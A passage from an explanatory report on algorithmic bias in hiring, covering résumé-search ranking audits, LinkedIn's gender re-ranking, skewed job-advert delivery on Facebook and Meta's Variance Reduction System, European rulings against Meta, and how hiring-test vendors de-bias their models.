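- The EEOC should consider new rules on how Title VII applies to predictive tools, or at least publish a report on the subject.
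- Regulators, researchers and occupational psychologists should reconsider what counts as validation, and especially how much a correlation proves.
- Advertising platforms and job boards should work to reduce bias in sourcing, and outsiders should scrutinise them more closely.

### Men and women in résumé searches

Outside researchers can measure some sourcing tools. Monster, Indeed and CareerBuilder let recruiters search a database of résumés and see a ranked list. Chen and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), searched the three sites for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. They estimated each candidate's sex from the first name. They used regression to test whether sex predicted rank after accounting for details a recruiter could see, such as education, experience and how well the current job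 title matched the search.

The model predicts the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's rank, so its coefficient for sex, b, translates into a ratio:

man's rank ÷ comparable woman's rank = 2^b

Among the top 100 results, b was −0.042 on Indeed, −0.028 on Monster and −0.071 on CareerBuilder, which give ratios of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.95. If a woman was 50th, a man with the same visible qualifications would be about 48th or 49th. By comparison, a current job title that fully matched the search reduced the rank number by 30% to 59% relative to one that did not match at all. The difference between men and women was small, but men ranked higher in all 12 models that Chen and colleagues fitted, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The models covered the top 100 and top 1,000 results on each site, with all candidates and with closely matched men and women only.

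When Chen and colleagues posted two résumés that differed only in the candidate's sex, the two appeared next to each other in the results. They concluded that the ranking algorithms did not use inferred sex as an explicit feature. The gap probably came from other differences between men's and women's résumés that the regression did not capture. Without access to the algorithms, the researchers could not say what these differences were or whether they had anything to do with the job.

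A gap of one or two places matters more if recruiters read only the first few names. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) re-examined 412 of the result lists, each with at least 100 candidates. For each list, the researchers looked for a plausible reading pattern, from only the top few results to most of the page, that would give men and women attention in proportion to their numbers. They found none for 8% of the lists. They counted any list more than one standard error from parity, so chance may explain some of these cases. They presented the exercise as a demonstration of their method, not as evidence that the site was biased.

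### LinkedIn's re-ranking

LinkedIn went further than measurement and changed its results. Its search tool for recruiters had ranked candidates by the estimated likelihood of a successful hire, which depends partly on whether the person will answer a message. In 2018 the company added a final step that rearranges the list so that men and women appear in proportion to their numbers among the candidates who match the search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, explained the method. They measure the imbalance in the first k results with a quantity called skew:

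skew of group g = ln(share of g in the first k results ÷ target share of g)

A skew of zero means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. If women are 40% of the matching candidates but two of the first ten results, their skew is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or −0.69.

The algorithm fills the list from the top. At position k, the number of women so far must be at least 0.4 × k, rounded down, and at most 0.4 × k, rounded up. The same rule applies to men with 0.6 in place of 0.4. If one group would otherwise fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. If neither would, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum. With invented scores, a page of ten changes like this:

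| Position | Ranked by score alone | Minimum number of women so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 93 | 0 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | Man, 91 | 1 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | Man, 90 | 1 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | Woman, 89 | 2 | Woman, 84 |
| 6 | Man, 88 | 2 | Man, 90 |
| 7 | Man, 86 | 2 | Man, 88 |
| 8 | Man, 85 | 3 | Woman, 80 |
| 9 | Woman, 84 | 3 | Man, 86 |
| 10 | Man, 83 | 4 | Woman, 78 |

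The page now has four women instead of two, and their skew is zero. The men who scored 85 and 83 have moved to the next page to make room for women who scored 80 and 78. Whether this is fair to those two men depends on whether the scores measured anything real. The order within each sex has not changed, so if the original scores undervalued some women relative to other women, the new ranking does too.

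In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half. The share of searches that met the minimum for both sexes throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the worse-represented sex went from about 77% of its target share to 99% (an average skew of −0.259 before and −0.011 after). The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of favourable replies they received did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of the product.

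This is strong evidence that LinkedIn could change who appeared in the results with little or no harm to its business, but it doesn't show that more women got jobs. Geyik and colleagues reported the total number of messages, not how many went to women. The method also takes its target from the candidates who match the search, so it can't help women the search missed because they listed fewer skills. Geyik and colleagues also proved that the algorithm can always meet its minimums for up to three groups but not for four or more, which makes it harder to balance sex and race together.

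*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* suggests that employers choose minority candidates more often when ranked lists represent them more fairly, though the size of the effect varied with the type of job and the candidates' profiles. In the experiment, 1,079 US crowdworkers acted as employers and chose four candidates from ranked lists for jobs in moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Professional recruiters may respond differently.

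An outside audit has since cast some doubt on how well LinkedIn's re-ranking works. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) used the cheaper paid version of the recruiter product to collect data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They inferred sex from first names, which matched their manual check 95% of the time. In nearly every search where they could see essentially the whole list, women were under-represented among the first 25 results. The shortfall almost disappeared between the 75th and 100th results, but many recruiters may never read that far.

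For the 12 searches with the fewest hidden candidates, Behzad and colleagues found that the skew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure of −0.011 at every page break up to the 100th result. Some skew is unavoidable near the top, since women cannot be exactly 40% of three people, but a shortfall remained after the researchers allowed for this. Part of that shortfall may come from LinkedIn's rule, which rounds the minimum down and so lets a group fall short by a fraction of a candidate at any point. In the table above, for instance, the first two places go to men.

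The audit was also limited by its small sample of 12 searches and by its use of the cheaper product, which shows only people within three steps of the account holder's network. LinkedIn may have changed its algorithm since 2019. Wrong guesses about sex would add noise, but random errors should disadvantage men about as often as women, and on average women were worse represented at every point the researchers checked. LinkedIn's results are most likely close to balanced over several pages and less so on the first.

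### Vendors' claims under UK law

LinkedIn published its target and its results. Most vendors that claimed to reduce bias gave fewer details, and the American ones designed their checks around US law. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, asked whether such checks made sense in Britain. They examined the public documents and patents of three companies with British customers: HireVue and Pymetrics, both American, and Applied, which is British. Like Rieke and Bogen, they had no access to the models, so they could assess what the vendors meant by fairness but not whether the products achieved it.

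The two American vendors tested their models against the four-fifths rule. Applied, which neither used that test nor scored candidates automatically, removed identifying details from each application, split the application into separate answers, and advised employers to have several people mark each answer in random order. It then gave the employer charts of how each group had fared at each stage.

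British law has no four-fifths rule, so a model that passes the rule may still be unlawful in Britain. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Tribunals may compare the share of each group that a practice disadvantages, but no fixed ratio decides the case, because the size of the pool and the context also matter. An employer can defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, though saving money alone is not enough. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues doubted that anyone could program such a test into a hiring tool.

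European data protection law, which applied in Britain too in 2019, also let people object to significant decisions made about them solely by computer. The British regulator used online recruitment without human involvement as its standard example. An employer could rely on an applicant's explicit consent, but consent has to be freely given, and European regulators doubted that it ever could be between an employer and a worker. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues thought it plausible that fully automated hiring was illegal in the European Union. They also noted that an employer might easily avoid the rule, since having a manager approve the software's decisions might be enough to make them no longer "solely" automated.

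They also found gaps in the testing. The models learned from current employees, so the vendors had no data on good candidates whom an employer had wrongly rejected. Pymetrics compared racial groups with each other and men with women, but not, for example, Hispanic women with white men. None of the three companies' examples or published tests covered disability. A year earlier, Rieke and Bogen had found no vendor that appeared to check for adverse impact by disability, religion, national origin or sexual orientation.

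Bias against disabled people is particularly difficult to test for. In *Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019), the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, pointed out that disability takes so many forms that disabled people cannot be treated as a uniform group. Two people with the same diagnosis may perform very differently on the same test, and many applicants do not disclose a disability. An impact ratio for disabled applicants as a whole could look acceptable while a timed game excluded nearly everyone with a particular motor impairment. The institute covered hiring more briefly in its annual reports, calling in 2018 for strict regulation of software sold as able to read emotions from faces, and in 2019 for a ban on its use in important decisions such as hiring. All three reports drew mainly on other people's research and contained no new measurements of hiring tools.

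### What became of Upturn's recommendations

*Essential Work* (2021), a second Upturn study, examined hiring from the applicant's side. Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs such as cashier or warehouse worker at 15 companies with more than 200,000 US employees each, including Walmart, Amazon, McDonald's and FedEx. They sent each company one application between early 2020 and March 2021, using an author's real name and a generic résumé, and recorded every page and the associated web traffic.

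Rieke and colleagues found less novel technology than the debate of 2018 might have suggested. The employers used applicant tracking systems to ask screening questions, and many also used them to give conventional personality tests, some with questions that had no apparent connection to the job. The systems could also rank candidates or screen them out, but the researchers could not see whether employers had switched those features on. The same product can work very differently at two companies because each employer chooses the settings and add-ons. The study also could not measure bias, because it had only one application per company.

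These employers had done little to follow the first recommendation, which called for disclosure and independent audits. They said almost nothing about the purpose of their tests or why an application had failed, and Rieke and colleagues concluded that outsiders could not fully assess such hiring systems. New York City has since required some audits.

Job boards responded unevenly to the concern about sourcing. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that LinkedIn had built a separate algorithm to make the gender mix of its recommendations more representative. Monster also used data on users' behaviour but did not correct for bias in the same way. It tried to attract diverse users and relied on employers to tell it whether the candidates it sent were representative.

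The recommendations to federal regulators were followed least. In 2021 Rieke and colleagues were still asking regulators to investigate employers on their own initiative and to modernise the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Regulators never updated the guidelines to cover predictive software, and the EEOC is now trying to rescind its part of them.

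## Facebook's delivery of job adverts

Upturn had warned that an advertising platform could skew the audience for a job advert without the employer's knowledge, and most of the evidence since then concerns Facebook. The early complaints were about targeting. From 2016, ProPublica journalists showed that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by race, age or sex. Removing those options does not affect delivery, in which the platform chooses which eligible users see an advert.

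### The advert auction

Whenever a user has a free advert slot on the page, Facebook runs an auction among the adverts that target that user. The winner is the advert with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score rates the advert's text and picture. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let the platform bid for them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Facebook's owner, Meta, controls all three quantities and shows none of them to the advertiser.

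An invented example shows how this can skew delivery. One hundred men and 100 women are online, each with one free advert slot. An employer bids $2 per click, and its advert has a quality score worth 1 cent. In each group, the best rival advert is worth 4 cents in 40 slots, 6 cents in 40 and 8 cents in 20. If Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, the employer's advert is worth 7 cents in a man's slot ($2 × 0.03 + 1 cent) and 5 cents in a woman's. It wins 80 of the men's slots and 40 of the women's, so a difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks makes men twice as likely to see the job.

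Skew can also arise when Facebook predicts the same click rate for men and women. Suppose that rate is 3%, but shops compete harder to reach women. The best rival advert is then worth 4 cents in only 20 of the women's slots, 6 cents in 30 and 8 cents in 50. The employer now reaches 80 men and 50 women. It could remove this kind of skew by bidding more.

| | Value for a man | Value for a woman | Men reached | Women reached | Men's share |
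|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook predicts more clicks from men | 7 cents | 5 cents | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Equal predictions, but rivals pay more for women | 7 cents | 7 cents | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| The same, with a bid of $2.50 | 8.5 cents | 8.5 cents | 100 | 100 | 50% |

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found that Facebook showed a careers advert more often to men than to women, apparently because of price. They ran the same advert in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The text was only "Information about STEM careers", and they targeted men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed the advert about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. The difference was 15% among people aged 18 to 24 and 45% among those aged 35 to 44.

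Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, against 0.131%), so lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. There was also no shortage of women on the platform. Lambrecht and Tucker considered whether the software had learned local attitudes to women, but the gap was not related to a country's figures for female education, women's employment or general gender inequality.

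Price better explained why fewer women than men saw the advert. In a separate set of data, advertisers paid more to reach women than men, especially in the age group where the gap was widest. Women control much household spending, and records from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to buy something. An employer that bid modestly would therefore lose more of the auctions to show adverts to women, because retailers would outbid it. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see the auctions, but they found the same pattern on three other platforms. On Google the price was 19 cents for men and 20 cents for women, yet men saw the advert 38,000 times and women about 29,000 times, according to a news article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). Tucker argued in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads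 Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same economics would apply to any product or service, including housing and jobs in banking.

An employer could try to correct the imbalance by buying separate campaigns for men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, the platform automatically refused the advert because federal law forbids aiming a job advert at one sex.

### Paired adverts

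In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by experiment, then looked for skew that price could not explain. The team, which included Rieke and Bogen of Upturn, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts, matched except for the feature being tested.

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an advert reached but does not report race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from other parts, so Facebook's report on where people saw the advert also indicated their race. The researchers could not classify the viewers who were outside those areas, about 10% of the total.

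To test the effect of price, the researchers ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

The researchers then fixed the budget and varied the content. An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics an audience that was more than 90% female. When the adverts had a blank picture and no text, only a link to the website, the audience was 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% male for cosmetics. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture restored the full gap. In another run, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although the click rates of men and women had not noticeably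 changed.

Such a fast reversal suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures by computer instead of waiting to see who responded. Ali and colleagues tested this by taking five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and making them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. If delivery had depended on users' reactions, all the white squares should have reached similar audiences. When the team targeted all US users, the hidden "male" pictures reached an audience about 60% male and the hidden "female" ones an audience about 45% male, much the same as the visible versions. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that software chose the audience based on the image file.

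Finally, the team advertised eleven kinds of job, with links to real listings. Each job's advert had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

Each of these figures depends partly on who was online and what other advertisers were paying, so none means much alone. Comparing the adverts is more informative, because they had the same budget and competed for the same people at the same time. But the team tested only a small set of adverts and asked Facebook to find people who would click, so the results do not show how large the skew is for job adverts in general. They also do not show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. If men are more likely to click on adverts for lumber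 jobs, accurate predictions would also have skewed delivery, and women who wanted those jobs would still have been less likely to hear of them.

### Jobs with the same qualifications

US law lets employers advertise to people with the necessary qualifications, so a platform could defend itself by arguing that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to rule out this defence. They paired real vacancies that called for similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differed, or probably differed, in their balance of men and women.

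| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, pizza (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart, groceries (more than half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales assistant | Leith, cars (women hold 17.9% of such jobs in the trade) | Reeds, jewellery (women hold 62% of such jobs in the trade) |

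In February 2021 they ran each pair of adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn, with neutral wording and pictures, and repeated the test with three different audiences. On Facebook, the proportion of women reached differed significantly between the paired adverts in all nine comparisons. For example, women made up a larger share of viewers for the Netflix job than for the Nvidia job. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and it barely passed the threshold. A small skew would have been harder to detect on LinkedIn, because it does not report locations with very few viewers, and the researchers needed the location to infer sex. In one set of adverts, this left 31% to 44% of the views unclassified. Even so, the contrast suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without a skew as large as Facebook's.

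These adverts asked the platforms to find people likely to apply. Advertisers can instead ask for "reach", meaning as many people as possible. On Facebook this reduced the skew, but the skew was still significant in seven of the nine comparisons. US law gives platforms some immunity for material that advertisers publish, and Facebook could argue that an employer who asks for likely applicants has chosen the resulting audience and is responsible for it. That argument is much weaker when the employer asked only for reach.

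The test accounts for qualifications but not for interest in the jobs, and women may well be more interested in delivering groceries than pizza. Imana and colleagues argued that a skew based on predicted interest could still be unlawful, because interest in an advert is not a qualification for the job.

The experiments cost nearly $5,000 and needed only the tools that Facebook and LinkedIn offer every advertiser. Workers can seldom test an employer's internal software in an equivalent way. The Meta employees who allege that discriminatory AI tools selected them for lay-offs, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026), face the same difficulty.

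### The settlements and the Variance Reduction System

In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits about ad targeting. It stopped advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from selecting users by age, sex or postcode, and blocked other targeting options that seemed to relate to protected traits. These restrictions did not change how Facebook delivered adverts, and the skewed results of 2021 came after they were introduced.

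The US housing department had also sued Facebook over the delivery of adverts as well as their targeting. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the delivery system discriminated. In 2022, after Ali and colleagues had published such evidence, Meta settled with the Justice Department and agreed to even out the delivery of housing adverts. It built the Variance Reduction System to do so. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reports that the system began with housing adverts in January 2023. Meta voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts later that year, so the settlement's targets do not apply to jobs.

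The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advert. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio of g − delivery ratio of g|

where the sum runs over the groups g, such as men and women. (This is not the variance used in statistics.) If the eligible ratios are 50% men and 50% women but the advert's views are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to remove it.

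The settlement sets its main target at this level. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81% must have a variance by race of no more than 10%. This is fairly lenient, because in the 40/60 case men see the advert two-thirds as often as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the rule applied to adverts. A variance of 5%, which the settlement requires for a smaller share of adverts, would pass.

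Meta reduces the variance by changing the bids. While an advert is running, the system measures who has seen it and raises or lowers the bid for a given user by a multiplier. In the first row of the auction table, men were 67% of the audience, a variance of 17%. Multiplying the bid for women by 1.5 would raise the advert's value for women to 7 cents, the same as for men, and the employer would reach 80 men and 80 women. Multiplying the bid for men by two-thirds would lower its value for men to 5 cents, the same as for women, and the employer would reach 40 of each. The variance is zero either way, but in the second case no woman gains anything and 40 men lose the chance to see the job. Researchers call this levelling down, and the settlement does not forbid it.

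Imana and colleagues found other weaknesses in the terms. The formula counts views, not people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. The targets also give every advert equal weight, however many views it gets. In a sample of political adverts, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all views. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest adverts as skewed as before, though there is no evidence that it does. An outside firm reviews compliance, but Meta pays the firm and supplies the totals that it checks.

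Race is a further problem because Meta does not know its users' race and estimates it from surnames and postcodes. Imana and colleagues showed in their study of inferred data that errors in such estimates tend to hide skew. Suppose one advert's audience is 70% Black and another's is 50% Black, and the method misclassifies one in five Black people and one in five others. The audiences will appear to be 62% and 50% Black, so a gap of 20 points looks like 12.

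### Outside tests of the system

To test the system, Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the same adverts with and without it. They switched it on by labelling an advert as housing. Real housing adverts must carry that label, so they used adverts for other things, including golf, a hair product, universities and insurance. They made 36 comparisons, half by race and half by sex, with a budget of $20 per advert.

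The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adjusted adverts. The low variances therefore show that the system delivers different adverts to a similar mix of people, but not that this mix matches Meta's eligible ratios.

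The adjusted adverts were delivered more evenly but reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. For the hair advert, which would normally have gone disproportionately to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six comparisons. The two versions of each advert went to different, though similar, audiences, so chance and competition from other advertisers may explain part of any single result.

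The system changed the hair advert's audience much less when the researchers labelled it as a job than when they labelled it as housing. The audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with the employment label. With the employment label, the variance stayed above 10%. This was one advert with three audiences, and it was not for a real job, but it suggests that Meta applies a weaker correction where no settlement binds it. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested adverts for education when they had no correction. In two of three pairs, Meta showed the advert for a for-profit college to a significantly higher proportion of Black users than the advert for a comparable public university.

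### Splitting the budget

Imana, Shen and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person, so balanced delivery need not cost as much as it does under Meta's system.

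Employers can't adopt this method themselves, because the 2019 settlement removed the targeting options they would need. Meta could do it for them, using the data on sex and estimated race that its system already relies on. Splitting the money equally also does not guarantee that each group gets the same number of views, if one group costs more to reach.

Splitting by group also leaves out anyone whose group the platform does not know. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied this problem with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers cannot target the unknown users alone. These users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has reason not to exclude them. Corpus and Koenecke alternated between two pairs of campaigns. The first pair had one campaign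 targeting women and another targeting both men and unknown users. The second had one targeting men and another targeting both women and unknown users.

The benefit was small. Men accounted for 55.0% of the views by users of known sex in the agency's original campaign for clicks, 54.7% in the split campaigns that included users of unknown sex, and 52.2% in the single-sex campaigns. Chance could easily explain the drop to 54.7%. Women cost more to reach in the single-sex campaigns, so equal budgets bought fewer views by women. Both kinds of split campaign cost more per view than the original, and the single-sex ones cost the most, though splitting the budget may still be cheaper than using Meta's system. The problem of users of unknown sex is probably smaller on Facebook, where most people state their sex. In the adverts that Ali and colleagues ran, at most 1% of the audience had no recorded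 sex.

### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, the human-rights campaign group Global Witness, based in Britain, paid to run real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording. After about a week, Facebook had shown the adverts for electricians and mechanics mainly to men and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results. Unlike the 2021 study, these tests could not rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation, because the adverts were for different occupations.

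The campaigners complained to the data protection and equality authorities in both countries. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had used an advertising algorithm that had a discriminatory effect based on sex, and had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. It did not find age discrimination, although the tests had also shown differences between age groups. Bannor said this was the first time a large technology company had been held accountable under a European country's equal-treatment law.

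Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data including age, sex, location and interests to decide who sees an advert. Platforms defend this practice by saying advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click.

On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the French equality watchdog, also concluded that Meta's algorithm discriminated unlawfully, and gave the company three months to correct it. The deadline passed in early 2026, but Anadolu Ajansı's article on the decision dates from October, so it does not cover whether Meta complied. Meta had extended its limits on targeting by age, sex and postcode from the United States to Canada and the European Union, but Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by sex.

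## The vendors of hiring tests and their claims to have removed bias

Many job applicants have to take a test before a recruiter considers them. By 2019, young companies were selling tests scored by software, and most of their websites mentioned bias. Raghavan and colleagues looked at what 18 of these vendors claimed and how they supported those claims.

### What the websites disclosed

The researchers began with the 300 best-funded recruitment start-ups on Crunchbase, a business database, and added 22 companies from Upturn's report and one other report. They dropped 39 that had no English website, then those that did not test applicants at the screening stage, which left 45. Of those, 22 made no predictions or had no test of their own, and five published too little to judge. In April 2019 the researchers recorded what each of the remaining 18 tested, what outcome it predicted, whose data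 it used, how it validated the test and what it said about fairness.

Eleven vendors used questions, six analysed video and six used games, with some offering more than one type. Fifteen mentioned bias, though some meant the bias of human recruiters. Only seven discussed legal compliance or the adverse impact of their own tests, and three (HireVue, PredictiveHire and Pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness defined it as similar selection rates across groups.

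The websites had less information about whether the tests worked. Only five of the 18 mentioned validation, and on two of those the vendors said only that they had done it. Pymetrics offered a small case study. Good & Co. published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire and an audit of how scores differed between groups, but nothing comparable for the algorithm that matched people to a company's culture. Some of the vendors' reasoning was weak. Knockri, which scored video interviews, called its software unbiased because its "full spectrum database" contained no benchmark of an ideal candidate.

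### How a custom test is built

Eight of the vendors built tests from data on a client's own employees. Pymetrics, founded in 2013, is the best documented of these because it later showed its code to outside auditors. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes its method.

The employer identifies 50 to 100 high performers in the job, and they play twelve short games adapted from psychological experiments. Nobody wins or loses these games; the software converts each person's style of play into features, 64 of them in the version the auditors saw. Pymetrics draws a comparison group from its database of more than two million past players, chosen to resemble the likely applicants. A learning algorithm finds the weighting of the features that best separates the high performers from the comparison group. Applicants play the same games, and the model scores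 how closely their play resembles the high performers' play. With the usual cut-offs, scores below the 50th percentile mean "not recommended" and scores from the 70th percentile up mean "highly recommended".

This method compares a firm's best employees with jobseekers in general, most of whom have presumably never worked there, rather than with its bad employees. The model therefore learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. Some of that may be skill, but some may only reflect whom the firm tends to hire. Suppose a trading desk has mostly hired young men, and young men react faster in the games. Fast reactions will then separate the two groups even if they do nothing for trading. The desk's worst traders may react just as fast, but the training data does not include them.

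The employer's choice of high performers is effectively the target variable, so biased performance reviews affect which employees serve as the model for applicants. The sample of employees is also small and leaves out everyone the firm rejected, and those who agree to play the test's games may differ from those who don't. A vendor can reduce the effect of chance by pooling data from many employers, but the test may then suit no particular job very well. Raghavan and colleagues saw no clear best practice here.

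Pymetrics does not give its models anyone's race or sex, but data from games can also contain that information. In the data that Wilson and colleagues examined, 30 of the 64 features differed significantly between men and women on one statistical test, and 19 did on another.

### The de-biasing loop

HireVue, Pymetrics and PredictiveHire all described a similar way to reduce group differences before an employer uses a model:

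1. Train a model on the employees' data.
2. Run it on other people whose sex and race are known, and calculate the impact ratios.
3. If a ratio is below 0.8, change the model or its data. HireVue and Pymetrics removed the features most closely tied to group, or gave them less weight.
4. Retrain the model and test it again.

Pymetrics runs the test on what it calls a bias group. This group typically contains more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their sex and race, with each demographic group equally represented. A model has to pass at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. If no version both passes and predicts well enough, Pymetrics asks the employer to reconsider which employees serve as examples, and if that fails, it abandons the model. HireVue and Pymetrics said removing features could reduce adverse impact significantly with little effect on accuracy.

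Whether that is true depends on what the removed feature measured. In an invented example, a job depends equally on planning and speed, and a separate game measures each. The two scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve. Men and women plan equally well, but women score 0.8 standard deviations lower on the speed game. If the employer adds the two scores and sets the cut-off so that half the men pass, 29% of the women pass, for an impact ratio of 0.57. Without the speed game, half of each sex passes and the ratio is 1.

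Removing the speed game would not have made the employer's predictions worse if the game had measured only familiarity with computer games. But if it had measured speed perfectly, the employer would have lost half of its information about each applicant. Within each sex, the correlation between score and performance would fall from 1 to 0.71, and the employer would reject some fast women in favour of slower ones who planned slightly better.

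### Why vendors do not use separate cut-offs

The employer in this example could equalise the selection rates and keep both games by choosing the top half of the men and the top half of the women. Raghavan and colleagues note that this may in theory be the best way to equalise the rates, because it preserves the ranking within each group.

The US Employment Service once did something similar with the General Aptitude Test Battery, which it developed in the 1940s. Because average scores differed between ethnic groups, it later reported each person's percentile within their own group (Black, Hispanic or other). A National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping the practice, on the grounds that minority applicants would otherwise suffer "higher false-rejection rates". But the Justice Department had challenged it in 1986 as disparate treatment, since two people who gave the same answers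 could receive different results because of their race. Congress agreed in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The de-biasing loop is designed to stay within this law. The vendor uses race and sex to choose a formula, but then applies the same formula to every applicant. As of 2019, Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court challenge to the practice, and they asked the EEOC to clarify its position. An opponent could still argue that choosing a formula because of its results by race is a decision based on race. In its 2026 opinion on disparate impact, the Justice Department objects to pressure on employers to make race-based decisions, and that objection would lend the argument some support.

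### What equal selection rates can hide

A test can select men and women at the same rate and still be much worse at judging the women. Psychologists call this differential validity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each are qualified, and the test selects 50 of each:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 22 | 32 |
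| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| Correlation between selection and being qualified | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The impact ratio is 1, and the overall correlation of 0.36 shows that the test predicts something, so an employer who looked only at the totals would see nothing wrong. But a qualified man has an 80% chance of selection and a qualified woman 56%, only slightly more than the 50% she would have in a lottery. This could easily happen if the model was trained mostly on high performers who were men.

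The damage may also affect the next model. Of the people selected, 44% of the women are unqualified, compared with 20% of the men. A manager who sees only the new staff may conclude that women are worse at the job, although the male and female applicants were equally good. If the employer then trains a new model on its best performers, few of them will be women.

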